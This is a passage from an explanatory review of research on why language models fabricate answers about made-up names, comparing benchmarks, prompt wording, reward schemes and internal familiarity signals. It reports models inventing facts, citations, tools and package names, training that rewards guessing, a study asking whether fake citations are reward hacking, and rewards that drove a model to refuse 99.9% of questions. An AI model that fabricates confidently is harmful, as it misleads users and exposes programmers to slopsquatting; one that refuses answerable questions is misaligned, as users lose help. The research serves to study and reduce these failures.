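The researchers fitted the map on three-quarters of a set of real facts and tested it on the rest. If o is the model's actual state for the right object, a relation's linearity is

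Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

Linearity is how much closer the map's prediction is to the right object's state than the subject's own state was, measured by cosine and averaged over the facts held back for testing. For example, if the Eiffel Tower's state has a cosine of 0.1 with the state for France and the prediction has a cosine of 0.8, this fact contributes 0.7. The measure uses only real facts, so the made-up names can't influence it.

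The questions "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" and "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?" show why this might matter. If the model uses a single mapping from landmarks to their countries, that mapping will also produce something close to a country for Tedoso Hall, a name the model has never encountered. The sound of the name may even favour a particular country. No such mapping exists from companies to their chief executives, whose names are close to arbitrary, so the model must have stored each one. It has nothing stored for Dalete Systems, so it has no obvious candidate and is more likely to abstain.

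In the revised study, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 relations with 200 made-up subjects each, including stars and their constellations, products and their makers, and superheroes and their archenemies. The models fabricated more often when a relation was more linear, with correlations of 0.58 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen, 0.66 for Gemma and 0.84 for Mistral. With only 15 relations, these figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for Gemma runs from 0.19 to 0.95), but all four stayed positive whichever relation the researchers left out.

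Linear relations might just be those with few possible answers. To test this, the researchers calculated an effective number of answers for each relation, which counts common answers more heavily than rare ones. This number and the identity of the model together explained 61% of the variation in hallucination rates. Adding linearity raised that to only 65%, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). But linearity did add significantly when they replaced the effective number with other measures of the answer set, such as the share of the most common answer.

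Which of the two is the cause hardly matters for the question-and-training view, since both make a plausible answer easier to produce. But the explanation based on stored facts holds only if linearity itself matters. Lu and colleagues call their correlations suggestive, not direct evidence for that mechanism. They did not intervene on the models' internal states to see whether fabrication changed.

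Results for real subjects help explain why models answer such questions so readily. Across 28 relations, when the models gave an answer, they were more often right on the linear ones, and their wrong answers there still tended to be the right kind of thing. On less linear relations, the wrong answers were sometimes bizarre, as when one model gave a vice-presidency at the publisher Condé Nast as someone's position in a sport. The shortcut that produces a false country for Tedoso Hall may therefore be the same one that helps a model place a real but obscure landmark.

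### Ratings of the names

The made-up names in the 15 relations also differ in how real they look. A made-up superhero might sound more fictional than a made-up company, for example, and that could account for some of the differences in fabrication. To check this, Lu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate all 3,000 names from 1 to 5 without seeing the other models' answers, and they report the ratings in an appendix. Gemini rated how much each name looked like the name of an entity (entityhood), something in the real world (real-world-likeness), an invented word (nonce-likeness) and fiction, and how well it suited its type.

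The researchers averaged each rating within each relation and recalculated the correlation between linearity and fabrication, holding one rating constant at a time. The partial correlation was between 0.67 and 0.70 for all five ratings. Controlling for the length of the names or prompts gave similar values, 0.68 to 0.69. The effect of the relation therefore doesn't come from differences in how the names look on average.

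The appendix doesn't report whether relations with more realistic names had more fabrication, or whether any rating mattered once linearity was held constant. Even if it did, the averaging would hide the effect of individual names. Suppose a model fabricated answers for 80 of the 100 most realistic names in a relation and 20 of the 100 least realistic. Its fabrication rate for the relation would be 50%, the same as if it had fabricated answers for half of each group. The average rating would also be the same, so the analysis couldn't distinguish a strong effect of the name from none.

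The ratings also measure how realistic a name looks, not how closely it resembles known names. The researchers didn't count similar real names, so their check is more relevant to the ordinary-name view than to the familiarity view.

### Changing only the instruction

Lu and colleagues also repeated the 15-relation test with different instructions to the models. The table gives the average hallucination rates for the same names and questions.

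| Instruction | Gemma | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a single short phrase | 64% | 21% | 48% | 87% |
| No instruction | 38% | 0.1% | 27% | 27% |
| Answer only if you know, otherwise say "I don't know" | 0% | 0.03% | 4% | 0% |

Asking for a short phrase probably discourages models from abstaining, because explaining why they can't answer takes more words. Removing that instruction lowered every fabrication rate, and telling models they could say "I don't know" nearly eliminated fabrication. Qwen's rate fell from 87% to zero, a larger change than any known effect of a name's form. The wording of coding requests seems to have a similar but smaller effect.

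Without any instruction, the correlation with linearity was still 0.66 to 0.80 in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Llama fabricated too rarely for a meaningful correlation. The differences between questions therefore don't depend on the demand for short answers. Names could affect fabrication under one instruction but appear to have no effect under another because the model abstains on everything.

### Why guessing pays

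An instruction can nearly eliminate fabrication, and Kalai and colleagues argue that models don't abstain without one because the usual way of grading them discourages it. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

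They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance that the answer is right, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of guessing the country of an obscure real landmark and a 1% chance of guessing the chief executive of an obscure real company:

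| Response | Usual grading | t = 0.5 (wrong answer costs 1) | t = 0.9 (wrong answer costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the country | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| Guess the chief executive | 0.01 | −0.98 | −8.90 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the usual grading, the model should guess both times. With a threshold of 0.5, it should guess only the country, and with a threshold of 0.9, it should abstain on both.

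Under the usual grading, a guess about a made-up landmark or company never gains points, but it doesn't lose any either. Nearly all test questions are about real things, so a model that can't tell whether something exists will score best by always guessing.

This argument on its own predicts too much guessing. Under the usual grading, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right is worth making, yet the models in SyntHal mostly abstained when asked for a chief executive. Their developers presumably rewarded some abstentions, or the models learned them from examples. The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the question. A common version samples several of the model's answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every guess is wrong, all the answers score zero and nothing changes. The training therefore directly encourages guessing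 only on questions where some guesses succeed, such as the country of an obscure landmark.

### Changing the reward

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared ways of training Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a collection of real search queries. They tested the resulting models on held-out questions from the same collection.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
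| None, only an instruction to abstain when uncertain | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Imitating the correct answers | 40.0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Reward of 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Reward of 1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Reward for abstaining only when every sampled answer is wrong | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Rewarding only correct answers eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. Abstention also disappeared on three other question sets that weren't used in training, including a biomedical one, so the habit of answering spread to other topics. The one-point penalty for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, turned more than half of the responses into abstentions. The model started with the same knowledge in every case, so the training must have caused the differences.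 But these questions are about real things, and the study doesn't show how much each reward would change answers about made-up ones.

An instruction alone had little effect here, as the model abstained on 6% of questions and got more than half wrong. In SyntHal, the same Llama model fabricated almost nothing when given a similar instruction. The instructions and questions differ, but the contrast suggests that the model detects unknown subjects much better than wrong answers about known ones. Some form of recognition therefore seems to affect when a model abstains, even if the question and the reward have larger effects.

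Small changes in reward can also lead to far too much abstention. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a small model, Granite, almost never abstained on medical multiple-choice questions when it lost half a point for abstaining, but abstained on every question when it gained 0.3 points. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a reward of only 0.05 for refusing led a model that searches for information to refuse 99.9% of the time.

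In the terms of the human overclaiming studies, such rewards mostly change a model's bias towards answering, not its ability to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. A change in bias can make fabrication more or less common for every name, while some names still lead to it more often than others. A large effect of training therefore doesn't rule out an effect of resemblance, unless the model always answers or always abstains.

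### Training to reason

Much recent training rewards models for solving maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how this training affects responses to more than 35,000 questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer, which a model shouldn't answer directly. Two models with added reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. The researchers also tested a third model family, Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Imitating good responses and learning from human preferences mostly increased abstention, but reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced it.

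*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also compares reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions, and attributes the reasoning models' poorer abstention to their reasoning training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained models themselves and found the same effect. After reinforcement learning on maths problems, one version of Qwen2.5 refused 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%.

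They reversed the effect by making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarding "I don't know" on those. The same model then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after the ordinary maths training. But the answerable questions in their tests were all maths and science problems, so the results don't show whether the model also began to refuse factual questions it could have answered.

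One experiment comes closer to testing made-up names. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a benchmark by Yin and colleagues that gives models tasks for which no suitable software tool is available. Reinforcement learning on school maths made models more likely to invent a tool, although the training problems involved no tools. The training can't have taught the models anything about tool names, so it must have made them readier to go ahead without a real tool.

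Reasoning models often notice a problem with a question and answer anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes Qwen3 models that point out a missing premise in their reasoning, then answer using a convenient assumption they invented. Li and Gu used a single unanswerable arithmetic problem to train the models to imitate a copy of themselves that had been instructed to abstain. Ten training updates improved abstention on seven benchmarks in maths, history and science. So little training more likely changed what the models do after detecting missing information than taught them to detect it. This would fit the earlier finding that a model can separate fake entities from real ones internally and still fabricate.

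Training can also reinforce particular errors. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) used multiple-choice questions that included the option "None of the above". After training had reinforced a model's own false answer to a question, the model became less likely to choose "None of the above". Models generally retained these false answers as training continued.

### Asking for sources

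Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, varied both the question and the training. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 models, versions of three base models at different stages of training. A third of the questions had no correct citation because the work they asked about did not exist. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after post-training.

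Naboulsi also varied whether the prompt asked for citations. Asking for them raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. A prompt that only asked for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so the request for sources had an effect beyond that of extra length. Because only the prompt changed within each model, this is good evidence that a request can cause fabrication.

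The evidence about training is less clear. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on the questions where it was most tempting, but the increase showed no such pattern. This could mean that training rewarded answers that merely looked well sourced, or that post-trained models follow instructions better and therefore produce citations when a user asks for them. Separating these explanations would require training the same model with different rewards.

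## Does measured resemblance predict fabrication?

The question and the model's training can change fabrication rates by tens of percentage points, but the name could still matter. To find out, researchers have to ask the same questions about many made-up names and compare the rates. When all the names look equally well formed, only the familiarity view predicts more fabrication about names that more closely resemble real ones.

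The most direct evidence comes from PHANTOMBENCH, where Jung and Gonen correlated several properties of made-up names with how often models hallucinated about them. Models hallucinated more about names that were closer to a real one, but the correlation was weak, and other properties that make a name look natural predicted hallucination about equally well.

### How PHANTOMBENCH makes its names

Jung and Gonen used 17 sets of real names to produce 36,901 made-up terms in medicine, science and law, and 25,510 made-up entities, such as particular festivals, elections, accidents and books. Most of the terms are medical, and 28,347 of them were built from a single collection of medical phrases.

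Each invented term is a real term with half its words replaced, either by words from other real terms or by blends, which join the start of one word to the end of another. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" form the blend "entermolecule", which replaces "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to give "entermolecule chemistry". Some invented terms, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", consist entirely of real words.

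To create entities, they combined a phrase that recurs in many real names with a rarer one from the same category. For example, "Methods in" is common in conference names, and adding "Intelligent Human" gives "Methods in Intelligent Human". After searching for existing names, they kept at most 20 entities per recurring phrase so that no phrase would dominate. The resulting names vary a lot in quality. "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" could pass for a real event, while "Hama Battle of Fort" reads like a scrambled title.

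Nearly every name therefore contains recognisable pieces of real ones. The benchmark can compare stronger resemblance with weaker resemblance, but it has few names that don't resemble any real name. It also has few slight misspellings of real names, like Michael Jorden, because the method swaps whole words or large parts of words instead of single letters.

### The same names, different questions

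Six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered four kinds of question about all 62,411 names: whether the thing exists, what it means, and what date and place go with it. Another 17 models or model versions answered questions about smaller selections of the names. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the model abstained in each response. On 120 responses that four people also labelled, it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another.

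| Hallucination rate | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 46% | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 51% | 24% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 25% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 14% | 9% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 14% | 1% | 4% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

Asking what a name means instead of whether the thing exists doubled the average hallucination rate. Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to invent information when a question assumes the thing exists. That can't be the whole explanation, because asking when something was first introduced also assumes it exists, and Llama hallucinated far less on dates than on existence. The scoring probably contributes to the lower rate on dates, since a reply that a term has no particular date counts as abstaining.

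Another possible reason is that questions about meaning allow more plausible answers. For a selection of terms, questions about a term's origin, uses and related concepts also led to more hallucination than questions about dates and places. A model can also often build a meaning from the words in a name, as with "levamisole dermatitis", but those words give no clue to a date.

Some newer models show a wider gap between hallucination rates on existence questions and meaning questions. On 1,060 made-up terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated on 6% of the existence questions and 42% of the meaning questions. It therefore abstained when asked whether the term was real but supplied a meaning when asked for one on at least 35% of the terms. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, had rates of 4% and 55%. If these models had simply mistaken the made-up terms for familiar ones, they should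 have confirmed more of them when asked directly. The direct question may itself have prompted them to abstain, but they had some means of detecting that a term might not be real.

### What predicts hallucination about a name

To compare names, Jung and Gonen added OLMo 7B to the six models, which gave them 28 responses to each name (seven models times four questions). They counted how many of the 28 were hallucinations. Every name received all four kinds of question, so a difference between two names can't come from one having had easier questions.

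They then used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the order of the names by a property matches their order by hallucination rate. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means there is no overall tendency for one to rise or fall with the other, and −1 means the orders are exactly reversed.

| Property of the name | Correlation with hallucination | Models with the same sign |
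|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the real concept it came from | 0.21 | 7 of 7 |
| Name probability (logarithm) | 0.19 | 7 of 7 |
| Most surprising word boundary | −0.20 | 7 of 7 |
| Similarity between its words (fastText) | 0.11 | 6 of 7 |
| Similarity between its words (e5) | −0.03 | 4 of 7 |

The first row comes closest to testing the resemblance hypothesis, and its results go in the predicted direction in every model, but their exact meaning is less clear. Jung and Gonen don't specify whether they measured similarity in spelling or in meaning, and the two can differ greatly, as "Turquoise Submarine" and "Yellow Submarine" illustrate. A made-up term has an obvious source, the real term whose words Jung and Gonen replaced. But "Methods in Intelligent Human" has no single source, because its pieces can come from different real names.

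The word-boundary measure is the highest surprisal at any join between words in a name, so it captures how badly the parts fit together. The surprisal of a word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability given the words before it. A word with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. In "Delta Air train crash", the highest surprisal is probably at "train", which is unexpected after the name of an airline. The negative correlation means that models tended to hallucinate less about names with one very awkward join. The ordinary-name view predicts this, because an awkward join is a visible sign that something is wrong.

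The last two rows show whether fabrication correlates with how closely related the words in a name are, as measured with two embedding methods, fastText and e5. The results differ between the two. fastText builds its embeddings partly from fragments of spelling, so its small positive correlation may reflect shared letters more than shared meaning.

### How large the effect is

Squaring the correlation of 0.21 gives 0.044, so how names rank on similarity to the source concept accounts for about 4% of the variation in how they rank on hallucination. If both measures had roughly bell-shaped distributions, a name from the more similar half would have a 57% chance of being among the half that models hallucinated about most, compared with 43% for a name from the less similar half.

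The choice of model makes a much larger difference. Given identical names, Llama 3.1 hallucinated in 7.3% of responses across all four questions, and Gemma 3 in 73.3%.

The true effect of resemblance could be larger than the measured 4%. With only 28 responses per name, chance affects each name's rate, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Several models also abstained on most names, so many names probably share the same low rates. Nearly all the names contain real parts, so they cover only a limited range of resemblance. A sample that ranged from serde_ultra to a name like copperlane might show a stronger trend.

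It could also be smaller, because the correlation pools very different kinds of names. Llama 3.1 hallucinated on 28% of the made-up legal terms and 2% of the made-up festivals when asked whether they existed. If the legal terms were closer to their sources than the festivals were, similarity would appear to predict hallucination even if it made no difference within either group. Jung and Gonen don't report correlations within categories or whether they adjusted name probability for length.

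The seven models are all small by current standards, so the correlations may not hold for the much stronger models available at the end of 2026.

### Closeness or an ordinary appearance

The three main correlations are nearly the same size, and they may partly measure the same thing. A made-up term that stays close to a real one will often have a high name probability and no awkward joins. The familiarity and ordinary-name views can each explain all three on that basis. Separating them would require a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly similarity relates to hallucination among names with equal probability:

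partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₁₂²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between similarity and hallucination (0.21), r₂ is the correlation between name probability and hallucination (0.19), and r₁₂ is the correlation between similarity and name probability. Jung and Gonen don't report r₁₂. If it were 0.5, the partial correlation would be 0.14, and similarity would account for about 2% of the remaining variation in hallucination. If it were 0.9, the partial correlation would be 0.09, and similarity would account for less than 1%.

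An effect of similarity could therefore survive this adjustment, but it would be very small and might not be caused by closeness to real names. Name probability is only a rough measure of how well formed a name is, so equally probable names can differ in how natural they look. A scrambled name such as "Hama Battle of Fort" is both less like any real battle's name and plainly wrong. A benchmark with many such names could produce all three correlations because models detect the scrambling.

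None of the five properties measures neighbourhood size. Similarity to a source concept compares a name with only one real thing, so it can't stand in for neighbourhood size, and the two can differ greatly in this benchmark. For example, "Polish Amarante municipal election" is an odd combination because Amarante is a town in Portugal, but thousands of real municipal elections have names of the same form. The prediction that names with many look-alikes lead to more fabrication is therefore untested here.

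Models with extra training in a field offer an indirect test. They should be more familiar with the field's vocabulary, so on the familiarity view they might fabricate more about names assembled from it. The legal model SaulLM did hallucinate more about made-up legal terms than the general model it came from (90% against 64%), and the medical model BioMistral did the same with medical terms (76% against 67%). But the medical model MedGemma hallucinated far less than the general Gemma 3 of the same size (47% against 90%). Specialised training also changes how readily a model answers, so neither result is strong evidence about familiarity.

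### Rare names and substitutions

Jung and Gonen also compared made-up names with rare real names, which had at most 15 matches in their web corpus, and common ones, which had at least 500. They calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, question and type of name. The rates for made-up names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare names and 0.31 with those for common names.

Models also abstained in similar ways on made-up and rare names. The researchers sorted abstentions into five kinds, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting another name, and compared the shares of each kind using the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, so it is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the typical model, the distance was 0.09 between made-up and rare names and 0.43 between made-up and common ones.

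Models seem to respond similarly to rare names and made-up ones, even though the rare names have appeared a few times in text. This limits what false recognition can explain, since a model can fabricate details about a rare name without confusing it with anything else.

If a model does associate a made-up name with one particular real thing, it will probably substitute that thing. To look for silent substitutions, Jung and Gonen searched roughly 72,000 responses from eight models for hallucinations that never repeated the made-up name exactly, and found 3,656. Half of these used a name within a normalised edit distance of 0.2 from the original. Most of the altered names didn't appear in the corpus either, and only 327 responses used one that did.

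They inspected 97 of those responses, which covered 50 made-up names. For 25 names, the model had only tidied the wording, for example by splitting a word in two. For 20, it had switched to a different concept, and the other five were unclear. Counting all 327 responses as abstentions would lower the average hallucination rate by only 0.45 percentage points.

Silent switches to a closely spelled real name therefore seem uncommon, but this search would miss many other substitutions. For example, it wouldn't catch the switch from "deathinducing excitation" to "death-inducing signaling complex", because the second name is eight characters longer, which alone makes the distance at least 8/32, or 0.25. Beyond a distance of 0.2, the researchers found too many open substitutions and errors in extracting the substituted name to count the silent substitutions reliably, so the benchmark doesn't give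 an overall substitution rate.

Some answers drew on similar real things without replacing the name. When asked about the "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that it wasn't a widely known accident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. Qwen 3 8B found no well-documented event of that name but mentioned a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta. Jung and Gonen marked both accounts as hallucinated. Of the 64 abstentions they checked, 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those contained false information. Resemblance may therefore shape what models invent even when their responses count as abstentions.

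Web search may change the role of resemblance. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chat products often decline to answer questions about these names after a search finds nothing. But a search for a name very close to a real one would probably return pages about the real entity, which could make substitution more likely.

### Mixed names and generated names

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared made-up names from two sources. They produced 8,000 "mixed" names by swapping words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. The animal "Penapis lusitanica", for example, combines one genus with the second word of another species' name. They also had language models brainstorm 1,950 names for businesses, events and products, such as "Storyhouse", an invented bookstore in Hong Kong, and used a web search to remove any that existed.

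They asked 13 models from 2024 to describe these things, and a judge model decided whether each response treated the thing as real. All 13 accepted mixed names more often than generated ones:

| Model | Mixed names accepted | Generated names accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% |
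| Average of all 13 | 58% | 24% |

(The paper's discussion at one point describes the difference the other way round, but its results are clear.)

The two groups name different kinds of things, which may explain this result even though it appears to support the resemblance hypothesis much more strongly than a correlation of 0.2 does. Mixed names consist of parts of real names, whereas "Storyhouse" is an ordinary name that needn't resemble that of any known bookstore. But a model may also have learned to accept unfamiliar species names more readily than unfamiliar shop names, because reference works cover species but not every shop in Hong Kong. If so, it would accept more mixed names even if they resembled real ones no more than the generated names did.

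Scientific names also make it easier to give an answer, because they contain details that the name of a bookstore does not. Claude described the made-up "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant of the genus Koponeniella, native to Mexico, and added that this was all it could confidently say. The genus is the first word of the name, and the question had already called it a plant. The second word commemorates Townshend Brandegee, a botanist who collected plants in Mexico, which may be why Claude named that country.

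The way the researchers produced the generated names may also have lowered those rates, because models often recognise that names they came up with themselves don't exist. To reduce this problem, Bang and colleagues had two models propose names and a third combine them, but all three were among the 13 models they tested. Another distortion has the opposite effect. The Gemma models refused every question about a made-up medicine because they decline to discuss even real medicines.

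Bang and colleagues also varied how often the city or country in a question appears in books. This comes close to varying the familiarity of one part while keeping the type of name constant. They report that models accepted the fewest made-up things in moderately well-known places, but then explain why models hallucinate more about those places. The result can't support either view until someone resolves this contradiction.

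### Two hundred bacteria that don't exist

Researchers at Helmholtz HZI designed the 200 invented species names mentioned earlier to vary in how realistic they look. They made 50 names with each of four recipes, and the results range from names no biologist would accept to names that follow every convention.

| Recipe | Example | Has the form of a species name | Contains a real part |
|---|---|---|---|
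| Two English words | Amber Field | no | no |
| Two Latin-style words | Solispira lumina | yes | no |
| Real genus, invented species | Mycobacterium ferrum | yes | yes |
| Invented genus, real species | Temporibacter coli | yes | yes |

This design can better separate the familiarity view from the ordinary-name view than either of the larger benchmarks. The first two recipes differ mainly in appearance. The second differs from the third and fourth mainly in whether the name contains part of a real one, much as copperlane differs from serde_ultra. All the names are presented as names of bacteria, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of HalluLens.

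The underlying paper, *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, charts the responses of 57 models for each recipe. But it averages them only across all 200 names and doesn't test whether realism or a real part makes models more likely to accept a name. The reported finding that models accepted a third of the names therefore neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis.

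The test also measures claims of knowledge rather than fabrication in the usual sense, which makes it more like the human overclaiming questionnaires than a request for information. Models had to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or answer "NA", and any rating other than "NA" counted as a hallucination. A model that claims limited knowledge of Solispira lumina is wrong, but it hasn't invented any facts about the species. According to Helmholtz HZI, the best models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge on at most 0.5% of prompts, and the weakest on about 65%.

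The researchers also compared three versions of the prompt. The first didn't offer "NA", the second did, and the third added detailed definitions of each level. Llama 3 8B wrongly claimed knowledge of 98% of the made-up species with the first, 97.5% with the second and 74% with the third. Offering "NA" was not enough for this model, but explaining when to use it helped. For larger models such as GPT-4, the rate was at most 1.5% with any version. When a model accepts nearly all the names or almost none, the form of the name can make little difference.

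### Package names that models invent themselves

In all these tests, the made-up name is in the prompt. Models sometimes also invent names themselves, such as when a programmer asks for code and the model's answer tries to install a package that doesn't exist. Security researchers study these names closely because attackers can register packages under them, a practice called slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models released in 2023 and 2024, using 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and checked the names against the live registries in November 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The newer models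 are about as reliable as the earlier commercial models, and the one open model among them isn't noticeably worse than the others.

These rates are far lower than the rates at which models accept made-up packages that a user names. Dasu and colleagues found that models went along with 94% of made-up npm packages and 63% of made-up Python ones. Churilov's test found the opposite order for the two languages, with every model inventing a larger share of its Python packages (4.4% to 6.0%) than of its JavaScript packages (1.7% to 2.9%). How often a model invents names in a language therefore doesn't predict how readily it accepts a user's made-up name. The two tests used different sets of models, but the gap in rates is so large that it probably comes mostly from whether the user or the model supplies the name.

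Spracklen and colleagues also measured how similar the invented names were to real package names. High similarity would not by itself support the resemblance hypothesis, which concerns how often models fabricate when they are given a close name, not how many fabricated names are close. A model builds package names out of pieces it has learned, so most of its inventions will resemble real names even if resemblance has no effect on whether it accepts a name from a user. Suppose 80% of a model's invented names contain part of a real one. If 80% of all the names a programmer might plausibly type do too, the figure is no evidence that resemblance raises the risk of fabrication.

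Mistakes in deciding which names are invented can also inflate similarity figures for invented names. Python programmers install the image library Pillow but load it in their code as PIL. A checker that looks for a package called PIL may flag correct code as a hallucination, and the supposed hallucination will resemble something real. Raj and Sahu report that half of the 179 package names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, many of them as apparent imitations of well-known projects. But 36 of those 90 flags were for "pil", and another was for "skimage", the name programmers use to load scikit-image.

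Churilov corrected for the same problem in a list of names that all five models had invented. An earlier version had 127 names, but 26 turned out to be correct ways of loading real packages. After further corrections, the list has 104. This overlap among models from four companies is striking, given that 81% of the distinct names in Spracklen and colleagues' data each came from only one model. The shared names may follow obvious naming conventions, or the models may have learned them from the same text. Either explanation would make models likely to write these names, but wouldn't show that a user who typed one would be more likely to get a fabricated answer.

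## Do familiarity signals inside models respond to resemblance?

Jung and Gonen found slightly more hallucination about names that were closer to a real one, but their data can't show whether a familiarity signal caused it. For a familiarity signal to be the cause, it would have to vary by degree, since a made-up name could at most seem partly familiar. Names that resemble known ones would also have to raise the signal more than equally well-formed names that don't, and models would have to fabricate more about made-up names that raise it more.

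Grzegorz Brzezinka measured familiarity signals in two 2026 studies of Polish names. The studies show that the signal varies by degree in some models, but they only weakly support the idea that it determines which made-up names a model will answer about. Neither study compared made-up names that resemble known ones with made-up names that don't.

### Famous, obscure and invented names

For *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka tested four versions of the Polish model Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names. The invented names follow Polish conventions, in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz", which is seven character edits from "Robert Lewandowski", the name of a footballer (a normalised distance of 0.39). Each prompt asked the model to say in one sentence who the person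 was or what the place was.

Brzezinka didn't look for a particular feature. Instead, the main measurement was how widely activity spread across the neurons of a layer (the individual units that compute its output) at the last token of the prompt. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + ... + aₙ²)

The concentration of the activity is the sum of the squares of these shares, and one divided by the concentration gives an effective number of active neurons. For example, four equally active neurons have a concentration of 0.25 and an effective number of 4. If their activities are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the concentration is 0.58 and the effective number is 1.7. Brzezinka also used a similar measure based on entropy. Unlike a probe, neither measure needs training on labelled examples.

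The better of the two measures separated famous from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in all four categories and all four models. For athletes, the study also reports how well it separated the other pairs of groups:

| Athletes | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

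These figures are somewhat inflated, because Brzezinka chose the best layer and measure for each model. When the labels for famous and invented athletes were shuffled at random, the same procedure reached about 0.70 in one shuffle out of 20. The scores with the true labels are far above that level. Famous athletes also separated from obscure ones just as well as from invented ones. Famous and obscure athletes both have real names, so the separation can't come only from something odd about invented names.

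The last row, which compares obscure athletes with invented ones, matters more for resemblance. The models presumably know almost nothing about either group, so a pure measure of familiarity should hardly separate them. The separation was slight in the two smaller models, but something about the names made a difference in the two larger ones. Brzezinka suggests letter patterns or partial familiarity with real name forms. The figures give only the degree of separation, so they don't show whether the invented names registered as more or less familiar than the obscure ones. Greater familiarity would fit the resemblance hypothesis, because plausible Polish names consist of parts that many real people share. But Brzezinka also screened the invented names for possible confusion with real ones, so the set probably contains few very close look-alikes.

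The signal was much less informative about whether an answer was true. Under a strict judge, the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest described 19, although both separated famous from invented names almost perfectly. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. Among the famous athletes, the measures of spread didn't reliably separate those a model described correctly from those it got wrong. A probe did better in the largest model (0.93), but the group with errors had only nine athletes.

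### Why the names need equal token counts

Rare names tend to contain more tokens than common ones, so a probe may separate invented names from real ones by length rather than by what the model has learned. In the Bielik study, token count alone separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.61 or 0.68, depending on the tokenizer.

Brzezinka controlled for this more carefully in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*. The study uses 1,200 real entities in the same four categories, divided into ten equal bands by Polish Wikipedia page views over 12 months. Brzezinka chose 240 invented names with nearly the same distribution of token counts. Token count alone now separated real from invented names at 0.50 to 0.57 within each category, close to chance.

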